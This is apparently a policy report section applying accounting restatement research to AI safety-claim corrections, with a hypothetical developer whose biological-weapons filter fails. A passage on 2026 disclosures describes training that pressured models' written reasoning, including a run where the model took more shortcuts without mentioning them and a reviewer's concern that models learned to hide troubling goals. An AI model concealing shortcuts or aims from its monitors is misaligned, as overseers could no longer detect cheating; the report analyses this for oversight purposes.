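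If the reporting period started at the first alert, developers would file too many false reports. A developer with 200 alerts a year, of which 10 were real failures, would have to file 190 of them. Starting the period when the cause is confirmed would be worse, because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and a developer that never found the cause would never have to report.

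Reasonable belief is the best of the three, but it needs a time limit, since the developer in the example left the flagged answers unread for ten days. The duty to investigate serious alerts could carry a limit of five business days, after which the reporting clock would start even without reasonable belief, unless the developer had recorded a good reason to dismiss the alert. The notice would then have been due by March 11.

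The rule also has to specify whose belief counts. If only senior managers' knowledge started the clock, staff could delay a report by not telling them. The non-reliance notice has this weakness, which is why Tarrow's clock did not start until weeks after its accountant found the payroll error. An AI rule could start the clock when any employee responsible for testing, monitoring or security learns of the failure.

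### How long companies took to correct their accounts

Some accounting errors stay hidden for years before the company announces them. Hirschey, Smith and Wilson (2015), in *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility*, measured the time from the end of the misstated period to the announcement. This delay was shorter at companies with better governance and at those that had changed executives or auditors, but was not related to the characteristics of the restatement. New managers may look harder for errors or be more willing to admit a predecessor's mistake, although some executives may have lost their jobs because of the error.

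Badertscher and Burks (2011), in *Accounting Restatements and the Timeliness of Disclosures*, studied a broad sample of restatements from 1997 to 2005. They counted the days from a company's first announcement of a restatement until it disclosed the final effect on earnings, and until it filed the corrected accounts. Companies typically disclosed the effect on earnings within a day when fraud was not involved, but took weeks or months when it was. Delays were also longer when there were several errors, or when the errors were large or had lasted a long time.

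The one-day figure may make companies look faster than they were. For most of those years, the SEC had no four-day rule for announcing a restatement, so a company could finish the calculations before announcing the error.

Schmidt and Wilkins (2013), in *Bringing Darkness to Light*, examined restatements announced after the rule took effect in August 2004. They looked for companies that had announced an error without giving specific figures, partly by searching non-reliance notices for phrases like "as soon as practicable." Their final sample had 154 companies, and 131 of the first notices gave no indication of the size of the error.

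These companies filed the notice an average of 3.45 calendar days after the date they said they had discovered the need to restate, and 94 percent filed within six days. But the corrected figures took an average of 92 days from that date, with a median of 52.5. A quarter of the companies took about 114 days or longer, and seven never published the details. The researchers selected companies that had left out the figures, so the results show how long such waits last but not how common they are.

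| Circumstance | Companies | Average wait | Average wait for the rest of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, irregularities or a regulatory investigation | 38 | 144 days | 75 days |
| Change of auditor | 21 | 138 days | 85 days |
| Error found within 90 days of the year's end | 49 | 65 days | 105 days |
| Auditor was one of the four largest firms | 109 | 83 days | 115 days |
| Audit committee chair had accounting expertise | 92 | 81 days | 109 days |
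| Correction increased earnings | 27 | 48 days | 102 days |

### Real investigations and strategic delay

The waits in fraud cases are probably long because, if managers have falsified records, investigators must find out which records they can still trust before anyone can calculate a correct profit. Badertscher and Burks concluded that long delays were "largely unavoidable" and that new rules would not shorten them much. An SEC advisory group had recommended replacing some restatements with catch-up adjustments, partly to reduce delays, but Badertscher and Burks found that those restatements already had the shortest delays.

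Companies took half as long when the correction increased earnings, which is harder to explain. After Schmidt and Wilkins used statistical models to account for fraud, the size of the error and other differences between companies, the wait was still an estimated 31 to 39 percent shorter. Auditors may check a reduction in earnings more carefully, which could explain some of the gap, and only 27 companies had corrections that increased earnings. Still, this is the clearest sign in these studies that some companies delayed bad news for strategic reasons.

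Other delays may have been avoidable, though not deliberate. In the same models, the wait was about 32 percent shorter for clients of the four largest audit firms, and about 38 percent shorter when the chair of the audit committee had accounting expertise. Better records at those companies may explain part of the difference, and Badertscher and Burks had found no significant link between the auditor and the length of the delay in their broader sample. But the results suggest that the people running an investigation affect how long it takes, so a regulator need not assume that every long delay is unavoidable.

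An AI developer should usually be able to produce a corrected figure much sooner than 92 days. Rerunning an automated test on a saved version of a model may take hours or days, although experts need longer to grade answers about weapons. The closest equivalent to accounting fraud is a model that deceived its testers, because the developer must then work out which other results to distrust.

### What starts the clock in AI law

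The three state laws and the EU rules count their reporting deadlines from different events. The table quotes the California Legislature, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and the European Commission's *Article 73*. For the EU's code of practice, it uses the summary in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

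| Rule | Time allowed | Wording that starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" |
| New York | 72 hours | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" |
| Illinois | 72 hours | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" |
| All three states, for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | "discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" |
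| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for a widespread infringement or infrastructure disruption; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | "becomes aware" of the incident |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for infrastructure disruption; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other listed harms | "becoming aware" |

California's law does not define "discovering." Suppose a developer learns in March that its model deleted log entries, but decides only in May that the deletion demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that it did not discover a critical safety incident until May.

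New York changed the wording of its reporting deadline twice. The 2025 bill started the clock when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred, according to the National Law Review. In December 2025, Governor Hochul announced a deal to start the 72 hours once a developer had "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text includes both triggers, joined by "or."

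A developer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough, even the later one. A court would probably reject this, since it would make the reasonable-belief wording almost pointless, but adding "whichever comes first" would have prevented the argument. Illinois avoided the problem by leaving out the determination trigger. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law kept the reasonable-belief trigger.

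New York and Illinois start the ordinary 72-hour clock when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but they start the 24-hour emergency clock only when the developer "discovers" imminent danger. A developer that strongly suspects people are about to die could therefore claim to have 72 hours to report. The emergency clock should start at a reasonable suspicion.

Article 73 gives a provider up to 15 days to report an incident, but the provider can't wait until it has confirmed the cause. It must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link." After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect link was also sufficient, according to Latham & Watkins.

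The reporting period in Article 73 can also start when, "where applicable," the deployer becomes aware of the incident. That phrase probably refers to a deployer that reports because it could not reach the provider. But if the deployer's knowledge also started the provider's reporting period, a provider that heard about an incident 11 days after the deployer did would have only four days left to report it.

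The EU allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a disrupted power grid, possibly because authorities can still limit the damage from a disruption while it continues. A correction rule could likewise set a 72-hour deadline when a fault is still active or customers could still act on the news, and a longer deadline for other cases.

### A short first notice and dated updates

In the March example, a notice published after the team confirmed the cause would be accurate but about a month late. A company using the model could have protected its customers by adding its own filter or taking its product offline as soon as it learned that the original filter was failing, even if it knew nothing about attached files.

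Early notices will contain mistakes. Hugging Face revised parts of its account of the July attack, and OpenAI added to its account in stages. Disclosure rules usually handle this by requiring a short notice quickly and the details later. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, but sets no date for the second. The three states make later amendments optional.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. It requires signatories to send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the developer in the example had given its first notice on March 14, its next update would have been due on April 11, two days after it found the cause.

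The companies that Schmidt and Wilkins studied show what can happen without a second deadline. They met the four-day rule with notices that left investors waiting for months. A correction rule could prevent this with a few requirements:

- The first notice names the claim in doubt and gives a calendar date for the next update. "As soon as practicable" is not a date.
- The developer publishes each update on time even if it has found nothing new, and lists what it has tested since the last one.
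- The developer gives a provisional figure once it has one, with a range. The engineer's sample of 200 answers would have supported an estimate that 24 to 37 percent of the flagged answers were dangerous.
- If the developer has no corrected figure after 30 days, it withdraws the claim until it does.

The 30-day limit is a judgment, not a finding from the research. It is shorter than the median wait in accounting because a developer can withdraw a claim before finishing its investigation. If the claim later proves true, the developer could restore it with the evidence.

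Regular updates also take work. A developer with ten open failures would write about 130 updates a year on a four-week schedule, and many would contain little information. Limiting the schedule to major corrections would keep the number manageable. The rule should also let a developer correct an honest mistake in its first notice without a penalty. Otherwise, the developer's lawyers will remove everything uncertain from the notice, including the provisional figure.

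Developers should start preserving evidence at the first alert, well before they have to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of a coming incident are often "easily lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of the incident. Article 73 also prohibits a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A developer that has saved the faulty version and its logs can repair the public model immediately without destroying the evidence.

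### Delays for security and law enforcement

Publishing a failure can make it more dangerous. If a simple trick reliably gets around a biological weapons filter, a detailed notice would spread the trick to people who had never heard of it. The developer can usually avoid this by warning customers that the filter is unreliable and explaining the trick only after fixing the filter.

New York and Illinois already allow something similar in the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer may remove details to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full version for five years.

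Delaying the whole public notice is justified only when revealing that the failure happened would cause serious harm. For example, police might be close to identifying someone who stole a model's weights, and a notice would warn the thief. Even then, the developer should report to the regulator on time.

The developer should not decide alone whether to delay disclosure on security or safety grounds, because it may also want to avoid bad publicity. Under the SEC's cyber rule, a company can delay its filing on these grounds only if the US Attorney General finds that publishing the incident would create a substantial danger to the public or to national security. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General must approve any extension. An AI rule could similarly require a written decision from a public authority, with an expiry date. A police investigation is not enough by itself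 to justify a delay. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement and still published its notice within days.

Secrecy is much harder to justify once a trick is circulating online. Attackers can already find it, and delaying the report mainly keeps customers who could protect themselves from learning about it.

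## What a correction notice should say and who should see it

The developer with the broken biological weapons filter must publish a notice by March 14, 2027, although it will not find the cause until April 9. Its engineer has learned enough from 200 flagged answers for a useful notice, if the developer separates what it knows from what it is still checking.

The SEC's non-reliance notice is a good model for a correction notice's contents, but an AI developer would have to be more specific, because a system card contains many separate claims and most of them may still be true.

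### A specimen notice

Call the developer Larkfield and its model Larkfield 2. Its first notice could fit on one page.

| Field | Larkfield's entry, March 14, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Safety claim affected | Larkfield 2 system card, January 12, 2027: "A filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons." |
| What Larkfield believed | The filter was working. It blocked 994 of 1,000 test requests before release. |
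| What Larkfield now knows | The model is giving dangerous answers that the filter should have stopped. Staff read 200 flagged answers and found 60 dangerous ones, so the true share of flagged answers is probably between 24 and 37 percent. |
| Models and dates covered | Larkfield 2, in the app and the developer interface, since March 1 at the latest. |
| How Larkfield found the fault | Monitoring software raised an alert on March 1. An engineer first read the answers on March 11. |
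| What to stop relying on | The biological weapons filter. Businesses that depend on it should add their own filter or take the feature offline. Larkfield is retesting its other filters and has found no fault in them so far. |
| What remains unknown | The cause, the date the fault began, how many people received dangerous answers and whether anyone used them. |
| Next update | By April 11, 2027. |

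Larkfield should quote the claim exactly, because a paraphrase can soften it, and name the document where it appeared. When xAI admitted it had tested earlier models only in English, it left readers to work out which model cards contained the wrong refusal rates.

The entry on what Larkfield believed helps readers judge how far the problem extends. In this case, the test result was correct in January and something broke later. If a faulty scoring script had produced the 994, every other result from that script would also be in doubt.

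Larkfield's managers would probably want to cut the two dates in the discovery field most of all, because those dates show that nobody looked at the alert for ten days. Customers need them to judge how quickly Larkfield would notice the next fault. OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face attack didn't include a comparable date.

The notice should identify the claims readers should stop relying on narrowly enough that they can act on it. If Larkfield withdrew its whole system card, a company running a chemistry tutor would not know whether to add a filter or rewrite its product. The notice should also list what Larkfield does not yet know, so that readers don't assume unmentioned problems have been ruled out. When Larkfield learns more, it should add dated entries to the notice and leave the old ones visible.

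### Headlines, body text and footnotes

A complete notice is of little use if it appears where nobody looks. Before the SEC tightened its rules in 2004, companies had more freedom over how to announce a restatement. *Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements* (Files, Swanson and Tse, 2009) compares companies that disclosed a restatement in the headline of a press release, in the body of a release about something else, or in a footnote to the figures.

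| Where the correction appeared | Average share return over three days | Average share return over about 20 days | Companies sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | −8.3% | −7.9% | 27% |
| Body text | −4.0% | −6.4% | 16% |
| Footnote | −1.5% | −3.2% | 0% |

Companies with worse errors may have been more likely to use a headline, which would explain part of the difference. But after Files and colleagues controlled for the seriousness of the error, placement still had a significant effect on the three-day return. It had no significant effect over the longer period, so a less prominent announcement seems mainly to have delayed the reaction. Most of the later decline was at companies with at least three analysts following them, probably because analysts went back and read the release more closely.

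Companies also had a legal reason to make corrections less prominent. Moving the correction down one level, for example from the headline to the body text, roughly halved the odds of a lawsuit. In *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, Furchtgott and Partnoy studied more than 1,600 companies from 2003 to 2009 and found that some managers combined restatements with other announcements to reduce the risk of being sued.

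Many restatements that companies disclosed only in their regular reports probably did not need a separate announcement. *Do stealth restatements convey material information?* found that these restatements were more likely than separately announced ones to leave net income unchanged, and that share prices did not react to them for up to 22 trading days. This supports reserving separate notices for major corrections.

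For AI, even a delayed reaction could do harm, because a business that discovers Larkfield's fault a month late has spent that month without a working filter. Outside researchers read popular models' system cards much as analysts read accounts, but a smaller developer's cards may have hardly any such readers. A major correction should therefore have its own page, with a headline that names the model and the failed safeguard, and the original system card should link to it at the top. The developer should not announce the correction as part of a new model's launch.

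### What companies do when no rule applies

In accounting, the earnings announcement is a closer parallel to the system card than the annual report is. Many companies announce their quarterly earnings before they file the formal accounts, and the figure sometimes changes in between. *Do Managers Transparently Disclose Earnings Announcement Revisions?* (Hills, Kubic and Sterin, 2025) reports that SEC staff said they knew of no specific guidance on how to disclose such a change. The company can file an amended Form 8-K or simply print the new number in the formal accounts.

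The researchers found 1,351 such changes between 2004 and 2021, excluding very small ones. Companies disclosed 47 percent of them on Form 8-K. UPS did not disclose its change this way. On February 2, 2021, it announced 2020 earnings of $1.64 a share, and 20 days later it reported $1.54 in its annual report without filing a new or amended 8-K.

Companies announced 50 percent of the changes that reduced earnings and 38 percent of those that increased them, which counts against the simple explanation that they were hiding bad news. They announced about 60 percent of the changes that made them miss an earnings target they had appeared to meet. Hills and colleagues concluded that managers were applying the SEC's guidance on restatements to a situation it does not cover.

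AI developers might likewise apply a correction rule to claims it doesn't cover, although they face less pressure from regulators and shareholders' lawyers than listed companies do. Even under that pressure, companies announced only half of the reductions. Trading around the formal filing was heavier when a company had announced the change, which suggests that some investors missed the changes that weren't announced.

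### OpenAI's notice of May 2026

Three AI developers disclosed in 2026 that training had affected, or could have affected, their models' written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers check it for signs of cheating or deception. The check depends on training not rewarding the model for leaving those signs out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader is given the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score.

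OpenAI had publicly committed not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models, as The Decoder reported. On May 7, 2026, it disclosed that graders had been able to see the reasoning of several released models during training. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and some smaller models. GPT-5.1 Instant came out in November 2025, so people had been using an affected model for about six months.

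According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI told readers that it had scanned past training runs with a system it built to detect this kind of error. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of attempts. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well the models' reasoning exposes their behavior stayed fairly constant. As a further check, it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

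The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and thought the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3 percent chance that the models had learned not to mention troubling things, such as a goal of gaining power. OpenAI's measure might not detect the loss of such rare remarks.

OpenAI did not disclose how much reinforcement learning it had done, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer considered this the most important missing fact, because even a tiny share of a huge training run could exceed the training in most published experiments on the problem. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and added answers to the reviewer's other main questions before publication.

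A restatement-style notice would have opened with the commitment that OpenAI had accidentally failed to keep, then given the date the failure was discovered. Redwood's account includes neither. The notice would also have listed the results that outside researchers should treat with caution if they had relied on these models' reasoning. OpenAI published the error together with experiments suggesting that it had done little damage. The biggest difference under a rule like the SEC's is that OpenAI would have announced the error first, if it was potentially major, and reported the experiments in an update.

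### Google's disclosure of October 2026

Google's evidence was more worrying, but it came from a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, not from a product. The details are in section 3.4.5.2 of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), more than 90 pages in.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while the vocabulary of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the signs measure real shortcuts well, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

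Google described this as a small run that was "not part of any production model," so no published claim about a Gemini model had proved false, and the proposed rule would not have required a correction notice. A long technical report is a reasonable place for a research finding.

The same passage would be inadequate as a correction. As Cheng quotes it, it does not date the run, so readers cannot tell how long Google waited to publish the result. A restatement-style notice would have included that date and stated whether Google had checked the training of its released models for the same kind of pressure. Readers cannot tell whether it did from the statement that this run produced no product.

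Anthropic made an error like OpenAI's that called more clearly for a correction. In a risk report on its Mythos model, it disclosed that about 8 percent of the model's written reasoning had been exposed to the training reward, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Someone using Sonnet 4.6 would have little reason to open a report about Mythos, so a notice should also appear on the system card of every affected model.

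### Choosing the audience

Larkfield could publish its notice, send it to customers or report the fault confidentially to a government agency. Each channel reaches people the others miss.

| Channel | Who can act on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Customers, researchers and people who never use the model | Attackers can read it, and many users will not |
| Message to affected customers | Businesses that can add a filter, and users who received bad answers | It misses everyone else and may leak |
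| Confidential report to government | Officials who can investigate or compare developers | Customers continue to rely on the false claim |

Of the three, only a public notice can reach people who do not use the model but are affected by it. It also lets outside researchers test the developer's account. Companies seldom volunteer this information. Rishi Bommasani, who belongs to a Stanford group that tracks AI companies' transparency, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies in a recent study regularly reported incidents.

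Direct messages prompt quicker repairs. A business with Larkfield 2 in its product should not have to check Larkfield's website every morning. Individual users sometimes need a message too. If a chatbot gave voters the wrong registration deadline, the developer could use its records to warn the people who had asked, few of whom would read a notice about the model.

Telling customers a few days before the public would give them time to prepare, but news shared with thousands of businesses would probably leak before then. If the developer is listed, some customers would also have early information that could affect its share price. Larkfield should therefore message customers when it publishes the notice.

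A confidential report can include details that should not appear in the other two channels, such as working attacks, customers' names and the amount of computing power used in training. Developers may also be more candid if competitors cannot read the report. These are good reasons to give a regulator a fuller version, but they do not justify leaving customers with a claim that the developer knows is false.

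For a major correction, then, Larkfield should use all three channels. A minor correction needs only the marked entry in the next system card.

### California's confidential portal

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) relies on the confidential channel, through a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The portal's incident form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a separate field for the model's name, though a developer would presumably include it in the description. It also doesn't require the form to ask which safety claim the incident contradicted or what customers should do.

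Large developers also use the Cal OES portal to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

The office reviews developers' incident reports. The office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the exemption does not stop a developer from publishing the same facts.

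From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the office will publish these reports, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* has a column for links to them. The attorney general will issue a separate anonymized report based on whistleblowers' disclosures.

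Readers of the annual summary may learn how many incidents occurred and roughly what kind they were. CalMatters noted that the summary will not identify the models involved, so customers could not tell whether a product they use was one of them. The summary will also arrive late, so the public might not read about an incident the office reviews in February 2027 until January 2028.

The summary could be even less informative if there were few incidents. If there were only two, almost any detail might identify the developer, so the office might have to remove most of the description rather than publish the useful totals by type that 40 incidents would allow. The summary would also omit any false safety claim that caused no reportable incident.

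The summaries could still help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common and whether the definition is too narrow, but they are a poor substitute for a notice about a specific model.

### Details that would help an attacker

On April 9, when Larkfield traces the fault to attached files, it should tell the public only that some requests are bypassing the filter, but give the regulator the full explanation.

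Attackers can infer even from this vaguer warning that the filter is worth testing. If Larkfield can repair the fault within a day, it should do so before publishing, which the 72-hour deadline allows. If the repair will take weeks, the case for an early notice is stronger. Determined attackers may find the gap themselves by trying thousands of requests, while most customers have no reason to check until someone warns them.

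After the repair, Larkfield should normally publish the trick so that other developers can check their own models for it. This is harder with models that people can download and run themselves, because the developer can't repair copies it doesn't control and the trick may keep working on them for years. The developer might then share the method only with other developers and the regulator, but users would still need to know that the safeguard had failed.

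A rule can let developers withhold the method of attack but require them to disclose the affected claim, the models and dates involved, and advice on what to stop relying on. Developers should also state in the published notice that they have withheld information, as SB 53 generally requires for published safety documents.

SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets from those documents, but a correction rule should let them withhold less. OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the amount of training behind its May notice, but outsiders could not fully assess its reassurance without that figure. A developer in that position could give the figure to the regulator and state publicly that its conclusion depends on an unpublished figure.

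## How stigma and penalties affect the decision to disclose

In its notice, Larkfield would tell customers that a filter had failed and that nobody had looked at the first alert for ten days. Some customers might sue or switch to a rival. If Larkfield's managers think outsiders are unlikely to discover the fault, they may prefer to repair it and publish nothing. Companies that restated their accounts faced a similar choice, and researchers have measured much of what they lost by admitting their errors.

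### Share prices after a restatement

The best-known estimate of how restatements affect share prices comes from *Determinants of market reactions to restatement announcements* (Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz, 2004). Across 403 restatements announced from 1995 to 1999, prices fell on average about 9 percent over two days, after adjusting for market-wide movements. They fell further when the restatement involved fraud, affected more accounts or reduced reported income.

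Later declines were much smaller. Scholz, in *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, found an average of 1.5 percent for 2003 to 2012, and *Short- and Long-Term Share Price Reaction to Announcements of Financial Restatements* found 1.58 percent in a sample of 553. The main reason is probably that fraud became rarer. Fraud was a factor in 29 percent of restatements in 1997 but only 2 percent in 2006, according to an earlier study by Scholz for the U.S. Treasury. A follow-up by the Center for Audit Quality found fraud in 3 percent of restatements from 2013 to 2022, and in 7 percent of reissuances.

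Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008) separated honest errors from deliberate misstatements, which they called irregularities. Share prices fell 2 percent after errors and 14 percent after irregularities. Most of the irregularities led to class-action lawsuits alleging fraud, but only one error did.

| Restatements | Average change in share price |
|---|---|
| All, 1995–1999 (Palmrose and colleagues) | −9% |
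| Irregularities (Hennes and colleagues) | −14% |
| Errors (Hennes and colleagues) | −2% |
| All, 2003–2012 (Scholz) | −1.5% |
| With a non-reliance notice | −2.3% |
| Without a non-reliance notice | −0.6% |
| Involving fraud | −6.8% |

Part of each decline reflects the corrected earnings rather than stigma. A company that earned less than it reported is worth less than investors thought, even if they don't hold the misstatement against it.

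It is less clear how long the damage lasts. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reported a study in which investors responded less to a company's earnings announcements for 11 quarters after it corrected irregularities. But Audit Analytics' *Long-Term Capital Market Consequences of Financial Restatements* found no significant abnormal return in the 30 days after 966 companies filed their corrected accounts. Both findings could be true, since investors may distrust a company's figures for years without selling its shares after it files corrected accounts.

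### Executives and directors who lost their jobs

Managers deciding whether to disclose an error risk losing their own jobs if they do. *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, 2005) studied 146 companies that announced restatements in 1997 or 1998. Within two years, 60 percent of them had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35 percent of similar companies that had not restated. *A Changing of the Guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) found that chief executives and chief financial officers were more than twice as likely to leave after a material restatement.

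Other studies found smaller gaps. In research by Agrawal and Cooper, described in the magazine CFO, turnover after a restatement was 14 percentage points higher for chief executives and 10 points higher for chief financial officers than in a control group. Pupecki (2024), in *Restatements and their ripple effects insights*, found that in 2023 chief financial officers left 30 percent of companies that restated and 19 percent of those that did not. For chief executives, the figures were 22 and 15 percent. The restating companies were also in worse financial health, so some of the executives might have left anyway. Auditors doubted whether 41 percent of these companies could stay in business, compared with 30 percent of the others.

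Outside directors lost their seats too, although lawsuits and the SEC rarely punished them. In *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, Srinivasan (2005) followed 409 companies for three years after a restatement. Director turnover was 48 percent when the restatement reduced earnings, compared with 33 percent at companies with similar performance. Turnover was 28 percent when the restatement increased earnings and 18 percent when it was purely technical. Some directors probably resigned to protect their reputations. In a dissertation on large companies, Pozner found that outside directors tended to leave voluntarily, while boards forced insiders out, sometimes as scapegoats.

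Some executives profit from serious financial reporting misconduct even after it is discovered. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, added up what executives gained and lost in severe cases from 2003 to 2015. The average gain was $10 million and the average loss $26.7 million, but 25.9 percent of the executives came out ahead. Companies had fired only 39 percent of all the executives studied when the misconduct came to light. The study excluded executives under criminal investigation, who could have gone to prison, and many of its amounts are estimates.

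### Lost reputation is larger than the fines

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. The companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value as the news came out. Applied to a company worth $1 billion, the researchers' breakdown of that $380 million would be roughly:

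- $93 million because investors now knew the company's true finances;
- $33 million for expected fines and lawsuits;
- $253 million for lost reputation, meaning lower sales and worse terms from lenders, customers and suppliers.

The estimate of lost reputation is whatever remained after subtracting the other two amounts, so it includes any mistakes in them. The sample consists of companies that the government pursued, so it is a poor guide to honest errors.

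In the United States, news of misconduct emerges over years. British data avoid this difficulty because British regulators used to make a single announcement after they had settled the fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used announcements from 2001 to early 2011 and found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines and did not depend on how large the fine was. They also noted a study of a broader set of American lawsuits that found smaller losses.

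Armour and colleagues found no share price reaction when the misconduct had harmed only people who did not trade with the company, such as victims of money laundering. AI developers could face the same pattern. Businesses that had paid for Larkfield's filter would be angry to learn it was off, but the victim of an attack planned with the model's help might never have been a customer. Legislators therefore cannot count on the market to punish false claims about dangers to the public.

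Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, or unwritten expectations. AI developers probably depend heavily on such contracts, because their customers can't inspect a model's training and have to take much of its system card on trust.

A restatement can also hurt rivals. Gleason, Jenkins and Johnson (2008), in *The Contagion Effects of Accounting Restatements*, found that share prices also fell at non-restating companies in the same industry. Among rivals whose own earnings looked aggressive, the decline was larger if they shared an auditor with the restating company. News of a faulty AI test might similarly cast doubt on other developers that used the same test or outside assessor. That risk would give rivals reason to check their own results, but also to hope that the first developer does not disclose the fault.

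### When silence is cheaper

Suppose disclosing a failure costs a company S. If the company stays silent, outsiders discover the failure with probability p, in which case the company loses L and also pays a fine F for concealment. A company that cares only about money discloses when S < p(L + F).

Suppose disclosure would cost Larkfield $40 million. If it stays silent, it has a 20 percent chance of losing $100 million and paying a $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is 20 percent of $101 million, or $20.2 million, so Larkfield says nothing. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

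| Change | Cost of disclosure | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $20.2 million | Silence |
| Fine of $3 million | $40 million | $20.6 million | Silence |
| Fine of $110 million | $40 million | $42 million | Disclosure |
| 40 percent chance of discovery | $40 million | $40.4 million | Disclosure |
| Loss of $200 million after discovery | $40 million | $40.2 million | Disclosure |
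| Disclosure costs half as much | $20 million | $20.2 million | Disclosure |

A fine changes the decision on its own only if it exceeds $100 million, whereas doubling the chance of discovery is enough to change it. When the fine is small, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the chance of discovery, p, is greater than S/L, which is 40 percent here.

The research suggests that this ratio may often be lower for honest errors. If investors treated a concealed error like an irregularity, then based on Hennes and colleagues' averages, Larkfield would lose 14 percent if a concealed error were discovered and 2 percent if it admitted the error. It would then disclose whenever the chance of discovery was above one in seven. But the irregularities in that study occurred at different companies from the errors and were probably larger. Researchers can't observe what a company that admitted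 an error would have lost by hiding it.

The ratio is much less favorable for deliberate misconduct, because admitting it may hurt a company nearly as much as being caught. The model therefore predicts that companies will be least willing to volunteer their worst failures. This fits the finding that most companies with material signs of backdated stock options never restated.

The chance of discovery is even harder to estimate. Karpoff and colleagues calculated that enforcement actions equaled 40 percent of all restatements, or 80 percent if half the restatements were innocent. These figures are too high to use in the model because a company that restates has already revealed its error. Amiram and colleagues used an estimate of 25 percent from earlier research. At that rate, they calculated, just over half of the executives in their sample could have expected to profit from misconduct.

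### What the model omits

The four numbers depend on one another. A fault that hurts many people is easier to discover and costs more once discovered. Waiting also changes the numbers, because each week of silence gives outsiders another chance to find the fault and lets more customers rely on the false claim.

The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, an executive who plans to leave next year or fears dismissal may gain from hiding a fault even when the company would do better to admit it. Clawbacks can make executives either more or less willing to disclose. Some managers will also disclose because the law requires it or because they think it is right, whether or not they expect to gain.

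Harm to other people enters this model of the disclosure decision only if it eventually costs the company something. If Larkfield's silence caused $500 million of damage to strangers who could never trace it to the company's AI model, Larkfield's expected cost of silence would not change. A disclosure rule should therefore aim to do more than copy what a profit-maximizing company would do.

### Fines under the state AI laws

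California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois' SB 315 allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, depending on severity, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York has the same limits as Illinois.

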